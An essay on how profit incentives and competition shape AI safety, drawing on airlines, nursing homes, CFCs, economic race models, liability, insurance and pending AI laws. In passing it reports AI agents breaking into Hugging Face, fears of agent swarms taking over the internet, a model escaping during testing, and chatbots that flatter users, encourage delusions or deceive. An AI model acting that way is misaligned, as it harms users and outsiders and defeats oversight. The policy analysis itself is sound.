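*Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose's study of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among the smaller carriers. An airline short of money may put off maintenance or training, although good management could also make an airline both safer and more profitable. All the airlines sought profit, so the study can't show whether public ownership would be safer. It suggests that a lack of profit can be dangerous in itself, which matters for any plan that would cut AI companies'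 earnings without reducing their need for money.

The results for nursing homes were much worse. Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied homes bought by private equity firms, which raise money from investors to buy businesses, often with a lot of debt, and usually aim to sell them within several years. An early version of the study covered more than 18,000 American nursing homes, of which these firms had bought 1,674. The researchers compared the same homes before and after the purchase. Because the mix of patients might also have changed, they used how far patients lived from nearby nursing homes to separate the effect of the owner from the effect of which patients chose each home.

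*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), the published version, found that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised short-term deaths among Medicare patients by 11%. The homes employed fewer nursing staff and complied less well with care standards. The earlier version estimated the increase at 10%, or about 20,150 deaths over 12 years, and found that more of the homes' spending went on interest, rent and fees to their owners. Most American nursing homes already sought profit before private equity arrived, so this study also measures the effect of a stronger profit motive. Debt and the owners' plan to sell quickly may explain part of the harm.

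### Quality that nobody can check

*The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, presents a theory that helps to explain these differences. They asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private contractor, given that no contract can specify everything that matters. Their main example was prisons.

Suppose a change in how a prison operates saves *c* and lowers quality by *b*, in a way the contract doesn't forbid. The change is worth *c* − *b* to society. A contractor keeps the saving and doesn't bear the loss of quality, so it considers only *c*. A public manager needs the government's approval and receives only a share of *c* − *b*. If, for example, hiring less experienced guards would save 10 but lead to violence that lowers quality by 14, the contractor would hire them, but the government wouldn't let a public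 manager do so.

Private ownership has an advantage when someone has to invent a better way of doing things. Suppose a new prison training scheme would be worth 12 units and take 5 units of effort to develop. A private contractor controls the prison, so it can bargain with the government for half the benefit, and it develops the scheme because it gets 6. A public manager has less bargaining power because the government could use the idea under another manager. A manager who expects to get only 3 won't develop the scheme.

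Profit is therefore most harmful when owners can save a lot by lowering quality in ways that nobody can check or forbid, and when new ideas for improving quality matter little. In a nursing home, relatives can't easily tell whether an extra nurse would have prevented a death. Nuclear plants have government inspectors permanently on site, and a shutdown is obvious. Airlines also have inspectors, and passengers hear about crashes. Nursing homes have inspectors too, so inspection alone is not enough. It also matters whether the owner loses money when quality falls.

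Frontier AI has features of both kinds of industry. Customers notice when a coding agent deletes their files, but they can't easily see that a company spent a week less on testing for a danger that would mainly affect strangers. No contract can usefully require a model never to deceive anyone, because nobody can reliably check. Frontier AI looks more like a nursing home than a nuclear plant on the harms that could be worst. But researchers still need many new ideas for making AI safe, which counts in favour of private companies.

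That advantage depends on somebody paying for the ideas. In the prison example, the government buys the better training scheme. AI companies' customers have little reason to pay for a discovery that protects only outsiders. Unless a government or donor pays for such discoveries, private companies have little of the incentive to innovate that Hart, Shleifer and Vishny describe.

### A single state-owned developer

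If a government bought every frontier AI company in its country, merged them into one public laboratory and banned anyone else from building such models, those companies would stop competing. In Gan's model, the hurdle for a month's delay would then fall from 8.3% to 0.25%, as it does under a common rule.

A private monopoly that still sought to maximize profit would face the same low hurdle, so most of that benefit comes from the merger, not the change of owner.

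Much of it would disappear if another country had its own laboratory. With two competitors, the hurdle would return to 5.0%. If each side also thought that everything depended on winning, the hurdle would rise to 8.0%, almost as high as for three companies. These figures assume that governments respond to rewards as Gan's companies do. Alexander also considered whether an authoritarian state could suppress harmful competition at home and concluded that it would probably lose to less restrained societies abroad.

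Public ownership would remove some pressures that a private monopoly would still face. The laboratory would have no share price to protect and no need to keep people chatting so that it could sell advertisements. Its staff would not have large shareholdings that a delay might devalue. An elected government also answers to many of the people an accident would hurt, though not to those in other countries. But the officials in charge might still want a success before the next election, and they would not personally bear the losses from a disaster, just as NASA's managers did not.

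Other dangers would remain. Researchers would still not know how to make very capable AI reliably follow its developers' intentions, and managers could overrule engineers or treat repeated warnings as normal. The laboratory might respond to a safety breakthrough by deploying a more powerful system, as a single developer does in Trammell's model. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could also continue, perhaps faster if most of the government's revenue came from its own AI.

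Government ownership would also create new dangers. The government would own the developer it was supposed to regulate, which would give it a reason to hide faults, as the Soviet authorities did. Researchers who disagreed with their managers could not move to a rival laboratory. A government that alone controlled the most capable AI could also use it to watch its opponents and stay in power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that concentrating AI in a few hands could lead to totalitarian rule, but also suggests that direct public control may eventually be necessary. It mentions a joint project of several countries, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. If every country capable of building frontier AI joined, the race between states would also end, but nobody outside the project would have a comparable model for checking its work.

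## How safety work can change incentives

The strongest critics of the argument from incentives reject its assumption that safety work and incentives are separate. Researchers can change four things that determine what a company gains by being careful: how much precautions cost, how much danger its leaders see, what customers can find out about its products, and whether rivals can check on each other.

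### What researchers can change

Safety research can change incentives by making safety measures cheaper. The owners of the invented $1 trillion firm rejected a measure that cost $5 billion a year because it was worth only $1 billion to them. If researchers find a way to do the same thing for $500 million, the owners will adopt it even if no law requires it and they care no more about strangers than before. Something similar happened with classifiers, smaller AI models that screen a chatbot's conversations for dangerous content such as instructions for making weapons. Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that its classifiers increased the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%. About a year later, it reported a version that increased it by about 1%.

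Evidence can change what executives fear. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw little sense in slowing AI down because the models of the time were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He may have had other motives too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

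A company can also avoid producing evidence. Under Anthropic's old safety policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this gave the company an incentive not to make the declaration, which was one of its reasons for rewriting the policy.

Tests can let customers compare products. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety ranking to help people choose a model. It combines five sets of tests and gives credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first. Some tests use common tricks for getting around refusals. On December 2, Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reported on another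 comparison, which found large differences in how leading models behave as agents. Models that anyone can download did worst. Both comparisons are too new to show whether buyers will act on them.

Finally, researchers can make it possible to check whether companies keep their promises. A company deciding whether to slow down wants to know that its rivals have done so, but now mostly has to take their word for it. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, as some banks do with government supervisors.

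### A safety method that costs nothing

Suppose researchers publish a method that makes any AI system do exactly what its developer intends, with no loss of money, time or performance. Companies would still race, but accidents would largely disappear. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model cut corners because precautions slow them down, which this method wouldn't do. It would also matter much less that owners count only a twentieth of the harm, because avoiding even that share would justify a precaution that loses them nothing.

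The remaining risk would come from what people intend. A company that wants users to come back every day could still make its chatbot flatter them, and a government could use AI to watch its opponents. Although the method would be free, a developer who used it to build a model that refuses every harmful request could lose paying customers. People who download a model could retrain it to serve their own purposes. The method would also do nothing to stop the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

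So research could in principle remove the part of the risk that exists because safety is costly. That is enough to refute the strong claim that no amount of mitigation reduces the risk. The weak claim still stands if the harms that developers and their customers intend, or don't mind, are serious.

### Safety technology and the safety budget

Safety measures require developers to give up some usefulness, and developers will give up only so much. Redwood Research describes two ways to improve this tradeoff between safety and usefulness. Better safety technology provides more safety for each bit of usefulness lost, while a bigger safety budget means that the developer gives up more usefulness.

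Suppose a developer will accept a 10% loss of usefulness, and two good safety measures each reduce usefulness by 6%. The developer adopts only one. If researchers halve the loss from each measure, it can adopt both for a total loss of 6%. It can also adopt both without that improvement if a frightening experiment leads it to accept a 12% loss.

Redwood Research considers two kinds of developer. One shares the safety researchers' worries but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. Making this developer better at building AI can make it safer, because it can then use more of its lead for caution, though rivals tend to pick up its advances. The other kind cares less about the danger but will make limited concessions to employees who might otherwise quit. In both cases, the people choosing the safety measures want the largest reduction in risk for a given burden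 on the developer.

The model fails when the pressure comes from people with different ideas about safety. A company trying to satisfy a regulator, the press or badly informed staff will look for the cheapest measures that satisfy them, and these may do little to prevent a catastrophe. Redwood Research thinks this situation is plausibly the more important one, so it favours techniques that outsiders can check even if the company isn't sincere. It also warns that greater public concern doesn't automatically give a company a bigger budget for measures that would help prevent a catastrophe.

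### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Rival AI developers might slow down voluntarily if they could check on each other. Fudenberg and Koh used a model of two firms that seek only profit to work out when this would happen.

Each firm can develop AI at any speed from zero to a fixed maximum, and can change speed at any time. Its profits grow as its own AI improves and shrink as its rival's does. Safety research raises a threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, at a steady pace below the firms' top speed. A disaster is possible only while the better of the two AIs is above this threshold. Both firms then face the same risk of a disaster, which would end their profits for good.

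Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms go at top speed for ever, with pacing, in which they advance together along the threshold and a firm that is ahead eventually waits for the other to catch up. A pattern is stable if neither firm could do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress at top speed raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress at top speed lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a share of top speed. In the simplest case, the yearly risk is the same however far above the threshold the firms are. Which behaviour is stable then depends on how this risk compares with two cutoffs:

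(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*

The lower cutoff is the growth in profits that each firm gives up when both slow down to the pace of safety research. Each loses some of its own progress but also suffers less from its rival's. If the yearly risk is below this cutoff, the growth is worth more to the firms than their safety, and they race. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the risk is above it, a firm in the lead would rather slow down for a while even against a rival that never will, so racing isn't stable. Between the two cutoffs, each firm will slow down if it expects the other to and race otherwise, although both would earn more if they both slowed down.

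The table uses invented numbers, with *α* at 60% a year and *β* at 40%.

| Speed of safety research, as a share of top speed | Firms race if the yearly risk is | Either is stable if it is | Only pacing is stable if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 10% | 10% to 30% | above 30% |
| 75% | below 5% | 5% to 15% | above 15% |
| 90% | below 2% | 2% to 6% | above 6% |

When the risk is 8% a year, these firms race if safety research moves at half their top speed and pace if it moves at 90%. At 75%, they may do either. Faster safety research can therefore change the firms' incentives, as defenders of mitigation say.

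But this example assumes that the danger appears in full once the firms cross the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also considered a risk that grows in proportion to the gap between capability and safety. Racing can then remain stable no matter how close safety research comes to top speed. The gap opens so slowly that the danger is years away, and the firms discount the future. With the same *α* and *β* and a discount rate of 30% a year, their formulas imply that racing is always stable if each year's worth of progress beyond the threshold adds at most 6 percentage points to the yearly risk.

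Safety research still helps in that case. At 6 points, two racing firms that start on the threshold have a 78% chance of disaster within ten years if safety research moves at half their speed, and 26% if it moves at 90% of their speed. Faster development doesn't offset any of this gain because the firms are already going as fast as they can.

A safeguard that makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold can have the opposite effect on incentives. In the top row of the table, the risk above the threshold is 35% a year and only pacing is stable, so firms that start on the threshold stay there and face no danger. If a new safeguard halves the risk to 17.5%, racing becomes stable too. If the firms then switch to racing, the safeguard will have raised their risk from zero to 17.5% a year. This would be an extreme case of risk compensation, but it need not happen, because pacing is still stable.

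The leader also keeps racing if capability is already far above the threshold, because pausing would mean giving up a long period of growth while its existing AI remained dangerous.

All these results assume that each firm can see what the other is doing. In another version of the model, a firm learns of its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a new AI, after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks an understanding can then build a lead before its rival notices and keep it afterwards. In the top row of the table, with a discount rate of 30%, pacing survives only if the delay is less than about six months when the risk is 12% a year, but it survives a delay of almost three years when the risk is 20% a year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting embedded evaluators reveal the firms' internal progress, because this would shorten the delay.

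This model gives defenders of safety work good support because selfish firms can hold back without a law, and faster safety research and better monitoring make that more likely. Critics can reply that in the middle range, two firms with identical safety research may race or pace depending only on what they expect of each other, and that at low risk they race regardless. Risk here is low only in terms of the firms' own lost profits, so in the top row they race even at a 9% yearly risk of a disaster that might kill many other people. The firms in the model know the danger exactly, but the leaders of real companies disagree about it, and nobody knows which range those companies are in.

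### Anthropic's race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks a company can also change its rivals' incentives by example, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its practices attract talented people whom other companies also want. When someone joins because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

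He admits that the strategy conflicts with itself, because a company that stays ahead has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

His account of recruitment is hard to check, but the spread of particular practices is not. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of its kind, and according to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies. OpenAI did so within three months and Google DeepMind in May 2024, though no law required it. Later that month, governments at a summit in Seoul persuaded 16 companies to promise such policies, and most of the other adopters followed after that. Government pressure probably explains much of this later adoption, but companies had already shown that what the governments wanted was possible. Williams and Freund write that these policies then became a foundation for laws in California, New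 York and the European Union. If so, the early policies had their most lasting effect through regulation.

Embedded evaluators are spreading in a weaker form. On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman matched Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements because nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign them, but judged that they fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI said it was meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Competition for a good reputation and government pressure both encourage these steps, so we can't credit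 them to either one alone.

Companies also copy each other in weakening their commitments, as when OpenAI followed Anthropic in allowing itself to lower its safeguards if a rival was careless. By the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' safeguards applies only where the cost is comparable. Companies' behavior has broadly fit that condition, since they have copied policies, reports and some outside testing but have not kept their full promises to pause, which could have made them fall behind.

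### Different companies under similar pressure

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Grades range from F (0) to A+ (4.3). "Existential safety" covers companies' plans and research for preventing a catastrophe from AI that people can't control.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Overall grade since winter 2025 |
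|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Same |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Down |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Same |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Up |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | Down |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | Same |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | Down |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | Down |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Not graded before |

Anthropic and xAI are both American companies that compete for the same customers, staff and chips, yet Anthropic's score is four times as high. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A company's leaders therefore have a lot of choice even under competition, and incentives don't fully determine what they do. Regulation doesn't either, since Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union.

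There seems to be less choice between companies on the kinds of safety that would cost them the most. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety. The results also weaken the case that companies are in a race to the top, because only one of the eight previously graded companies had improved and four had got worse. Some of that decline may come from two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

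The grades are opinions, and they partly reward openness, because companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey. Four of the nine didn't answer it. The panel included David Krueger, who already believed that most of the existential risk from AI is structural. These limitations cast more doubt on the exact scores than on a gap as wide as the one between Anthropic and xAI. But if any one frontier company could cause a catastrophe, the worst grades among the most capable developers matter more than the best.

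### Selling safety

In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston argues that people trust air travel because of decades of safety work, and that a $300 billion cybersecurity industry made it possible to do business on the internet. He expects AI to follow the same pattern. Ralston runs a fund that invests in AI safety companies, so he has a financial interest in the idea that safety is profitable. The fund has backed Lucid Computing, which can prove where in the world an AI model is running, the AI Underwriting Company, which writes insurance standards for AI agents, and Chimera Cybersecurity, which defends small businesses against attacks.

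One objection is that customers pay to avoid their own losses rather than society's. A small business buys protection for its own computers, and an insurer's client wants cover for what its agents might cost it. Ralston largely accepts this, writing that markets alone are unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers, including misaligned AI that threatens human existence and surveillance that keeps authoritarian rulers in power.

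Customers' own interests extend further than the objection implies. Artificial Analysis built its list of risks with Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies, and its first ranking covers cyberattacks, child safety, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These harms would mostly fall on outsiders, but no business wants its chatbot involved in them. The list also includes sycophancy, deception and manipulative design, which are to be covered later. Its examples don't include a model escaping while its developer tests it or a developer moving too fast, and customers choosing between finished products could do little about either.

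Customers sometimes want the harmful product. In the winter of 2025–26, after users made sexualised pictures of real people with Grok, xAI's chatbot, the company responded in part by limiting image generation to paying subscribers.

Safety businesses may do more good indirectly. A government can more easily require a safeguard that companies can already buy, and proof of where a model is running could help countries check compliance with an agreement on AI. These benefits depend on governments passing the law or signing the agreement.

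### DuPont and the ozone layer

The chemical company DuPont once made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs rise into the stratosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys the ozone protecting people from ultraviolet light. The resulting skin cancers would be an externality, spread across the world and delayed by decades. DuPont told Congress that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a threat to health, but maintained that the evidence so far did not show one.

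CFCs were easier to replace in spray cans than in refrigerators and foam. Spray can manufacturers could use pumps or hydrocarbon gases, which were often cheaper, and worried customers were already avoiding CFC sprays. Some companies switched before the US government banned most of these sprays in 1978. For refrigerators and foam, the substitutes DuPont found would have cost several times as much as CFCs. DuPont wound down its search around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely and nobody had a reason to buy a more expensive gas, even though Molina and Rowland's theory still stood.

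In May 1985 three British scientists, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. They suspected CFCs, but nobody had yet proved the connection. The next year DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and in September 1986 it endorsed an international limit. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont saw a commercial opportunity, because many companies could make CFCs but few could develop the replacements. American producers also feared that their government would restrict CFCs on its own, as it had in spray cans, and leave foreign rivals unrestricted.

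The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed its members to halving their use of CFCs by the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. DuPont still refused to give up the product. On March 4, 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence didn't call for dramatic cuts. On March 15 a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced on March 24 that it would phase out CFCs completely.

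The science best explains that last reversal, which took less than three weeks. The Senate also approved the treaty that month, but DuPont had known its terms since September. However, science alone had achieved little for refrigerators and foam in the previous 14 years. A common rule gave DuPont customers for the expensive substitutes and bound its competitors, and the prospect of substitutes made governments and producers more willing to accept the rule. The market started to move by itself only for spray cans, where the safer product was often cheaper.

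The world phased out nearly all CFC production even though DuPont sought profit throughout. That counts against the idea that danger must persist while companies are run for profit. It also supports the weak claim, because mitigation without a binding rule would have left most CFC refrigerants in use.

AI companies have more to lose than DuPont did. CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and its customers wanted to keep food cold, which they could do with another gas. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, and their customers want the capabilities that make it dangerous.

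CFCs are also easier to police than AI development. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that air samples showed rising emissions of one CFC that countries had supposedly stopped making. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Air samples can't reveal a secret training run, so an agreement to slow AI down would depend much more on access to the companies.

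## Changing the incentives by law and ownership

Governments could try to change what AI companies stand to gain, as they did with DuPont. They can make companies pay for more of the harm they cause, slow all of them down at once, shrink the reward for winning, or take the companies over. Only a takeover would end profit-driven development. The other measures would keep it but are meant to remove one of the reasons it is dangerous.

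### Damages for near misses

Liability targets the first premise of the argument from incentives, that companies do not pay for much of the harm they cause. Brookings traces the idea to English common law, which required anyone who sold a good or service to anticipate and reduce the harm it might do. But if a company worth $1 trillion caused $20 trillion in harm, a court could not collect the full amount.

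The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would let courts charge companies for risking a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been an enormous one, the developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages based on the size and likelihood of the disaster it had risked.

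The invented firm is worth $1 trillion and has a 0.5% yearly risk of causing a $20 trillion disaster. It could never pay $19 trillion of that, so it imposes an expected $95 billion of harm a year that nobody could recover from it. If smaller accidents with the same cause happen once every ten years, punitive damages of $950 billion for each one would cost the firm an average of $95 billion a year, equal to the harm nobody could recover. A safety measure that cuts both kinds of accident by a fifth would cost the owners $5 billion a year and be worth $20 billion a year to society. The table shows what it would be worth to the owners with these damages in place.

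| Yearly chance of a smaller accident | Punitive damages needed for each one | Yearly value of the measure to the owners |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $950 billion | $20 billion |
| 1% | $9.5 trillion | $3 billion |
| 0% | None possible | $1 billion |

In the second row, the damages exceed the company's value, so the owners again reject the measure. Weil's proposal works best when frequent small accidents precede a disaster, and least well when the disaster comes without warning and costs far more than the company is worth.

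American courts would also struggle to award such sums. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident caused $1 billion in damage, Weil's award would be 950 times the compensation. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

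Weil's proposal is meant for accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. Compensating for the economic damage, which Amodei called minimal, would cost a company like OpenAI almost nothing, but he feared that a more capable swarm could do far worse.

Most of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern its own users. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, 2026, after Florida did so in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

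These suits bear on a different premise, that AI can do serious harm while giving its buyers what they want. A state can sue over a chatbot that people enjoy without waiting for each user to notice the harm and find a lawyer. If the states win, a company that makes its chatbot too agreeable will have to weigh the legal cost against the extra visits. The suits will do much less for people who have never used ChatGPT.

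### Insurance and the lesson of workers' compensation

A law that makes companies buy insurance would let victims recover more than the company owns. It would also give the insurer a reason to keep its client careful. But insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company that is covered has less to lose, which economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh moral hazard. An insurer can charge risky clients more, leave them to pay part of each claim, inspect them, refuse to cover them, or pay for safety research.

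Trout finds the most room for improvement with catastrophes that hurt people other than customers. But insurers competing for business have sometimes charged too little for risk, or encouraged clients to meet requirements superficially and hide information. Trout therefore favours a law that would lead the few largest developers to buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its clients would own. Members would have a reason to watch each other because they would help pay for each other's accidents. The law would also bar a company from using an insurer that it alone owns, because the company would still bear the risk itself.

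American states tested compulsory compensation on a large scale a century ago. Until then, injured workers usually had to prove their employer was negligent, and they could lose if a fellow worker had caused the accident. In *Work-Accidents and the Law* (1910), Crystal Eastman counted 526 deaths at work in one year in the county around Pittsburgh. When a married man died, the employer paid his family $100 or less in more than half the cases. Between 1911 and 1920, most states passed workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay fixed benefits whoever was at fault. Most employers bought insurance to cover the cost, and insurers charged many of the larger ones according to their accident records.

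The effect on safety depended on the industry. James Chelius found in *Liability for Industrial Accidents* (1976) that deaths from machinery fell, compared with the national trend, in states that changed their laws. But Price Fishback found in *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987) that fatal accident rates in coal mines rose after the change. Miners worked in scattered underground rooms, where supervisors seldom saw them. Mine owners may have found it cheaper to pay the families of dead miners than to supervise more closely, and miners with better accident compensation may have taken more risks to dig more coal. For a later period, Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989) that workplace death rates would have been more than 20% higher without workers' compensation.

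Making employers pay for workplace accidents probably saved many lives overall, but it failed where employers couldn't cheaply monitor what was happening. An insurer of AI companies would need its own inspectors inside them, and it would lack the thousands of claims from which insurers learned which factories were dangerous.

The closest American arrangement for catastrophes covers nuclear power. If one reactor has a serious accident, the owners of all the others must contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. This is less than a thousandth of the hypothetical $20 trillion disaster. Insurance can't compensate the victims of harm on that scale, so at best it can pay for inspections beforehand.

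### The appeal to pace the frontier

A rule that binds every competitor addresses both the reward for speed and the weakness of voluntary promises. If the rule limits speed, it also stops companies from offsetting a safety gain by developing AI faster.

The best-known request for such a limit came from employees of AI companies. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 of them published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes their explanation that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not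 to unilaterally slow" down. OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The letter asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown itself, and some signatories had doubts even about that. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

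Amodei went further in September and proposed a three-step plan. The first step is the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has already promised to admit. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, as a one-year delay did in Gan's model.

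Besides Altman and Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the idea, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes his advice as "Run as fast as you can." Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to compete, so Huang also has money at stake.

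The second step could be illegal without the government's help. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a joint pause might count as such an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies, and proposes that Congress or the regulators specify which safety agreements are allowed. One leading developer, quoted in Lawfare, said it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Legal permission and a way to check on rivals might be enough for that company to do so.

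Checks on AI companies work only if they have consequences. Amodei compared outside evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. An evaluator who finds that Anthropic is going too fast can tell the public, but cannot fine the company or stop it.

The US government can already stop a model release when it wants to. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Fortune also noted that the administration acted with few rules and little transparency. A company that can't tell what would get its next model blocked has little reason to spend money on preventing a block. Written rules would give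 companies that reason. The AI Futures Project suggests that it may be good to start with domestic rules instead of waiting for an international agreement.

### Whether slower competition protects the leaders

In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) argues that AI companies want a slowdown for commercial reasons. In his account, customers can switch chatbots easily, so a company that stops paying for better models loses its customers before it has recovered what it spent on the last one. The companies could escape this only by agreeing not to compete, but antitrust law forbids that, and their models would be replaced by Chinese ones that anyone can download and that are about four months behind the leading American models. Fear of superintelligence, he says, gives the government a reason to permit the agreement and ban the Chinese models. He points out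 that large technology companies have colluded before, for instance by secretly promising not to recruit each other's engineers.

Ben Horowitz, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs technology start-ups, makes a related complaint as an investor. In *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), he defends openly available models as vital to security and competition, and discusses what would happen if a few companies came to dominate AI.

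Doctorow and the economists who favour a common rule agree that the companies would be better off if they slowed down together. The companies therefore have a selfish reason to ask for the rule, but the danger could still be real. A cartel normally hurts the public by restricting output that people want. If the output endangers people who never bought it, the restriction may be worth the higher prices.

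The details of the rule therefore matter more than the motives of those who ask for it. A limit on only the most capable models would hurt the leaders, because a developer four months behind could catch up in four months. The leaders would then want a second rule to hold the followers back, and that rule would be much better evidence for Doctorow's theory. Anthropic has asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). It also said, in a statement Willison quotes, that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". A government could reduce the danger of a cartel by permitting agreements on safety and speed but still prosecuting agreements on prices.

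### Laws and bills in December 2026

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Law or proposal | Status | Main demands on developers | Further powers or penalties |
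|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and power to withdraw a model |
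| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Not law | Undergo evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Not law | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Government can block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Admit government evaluators and pay for models' unintended actions against third parties | Government can block a dangerous model and limit how fast capabilities grow |

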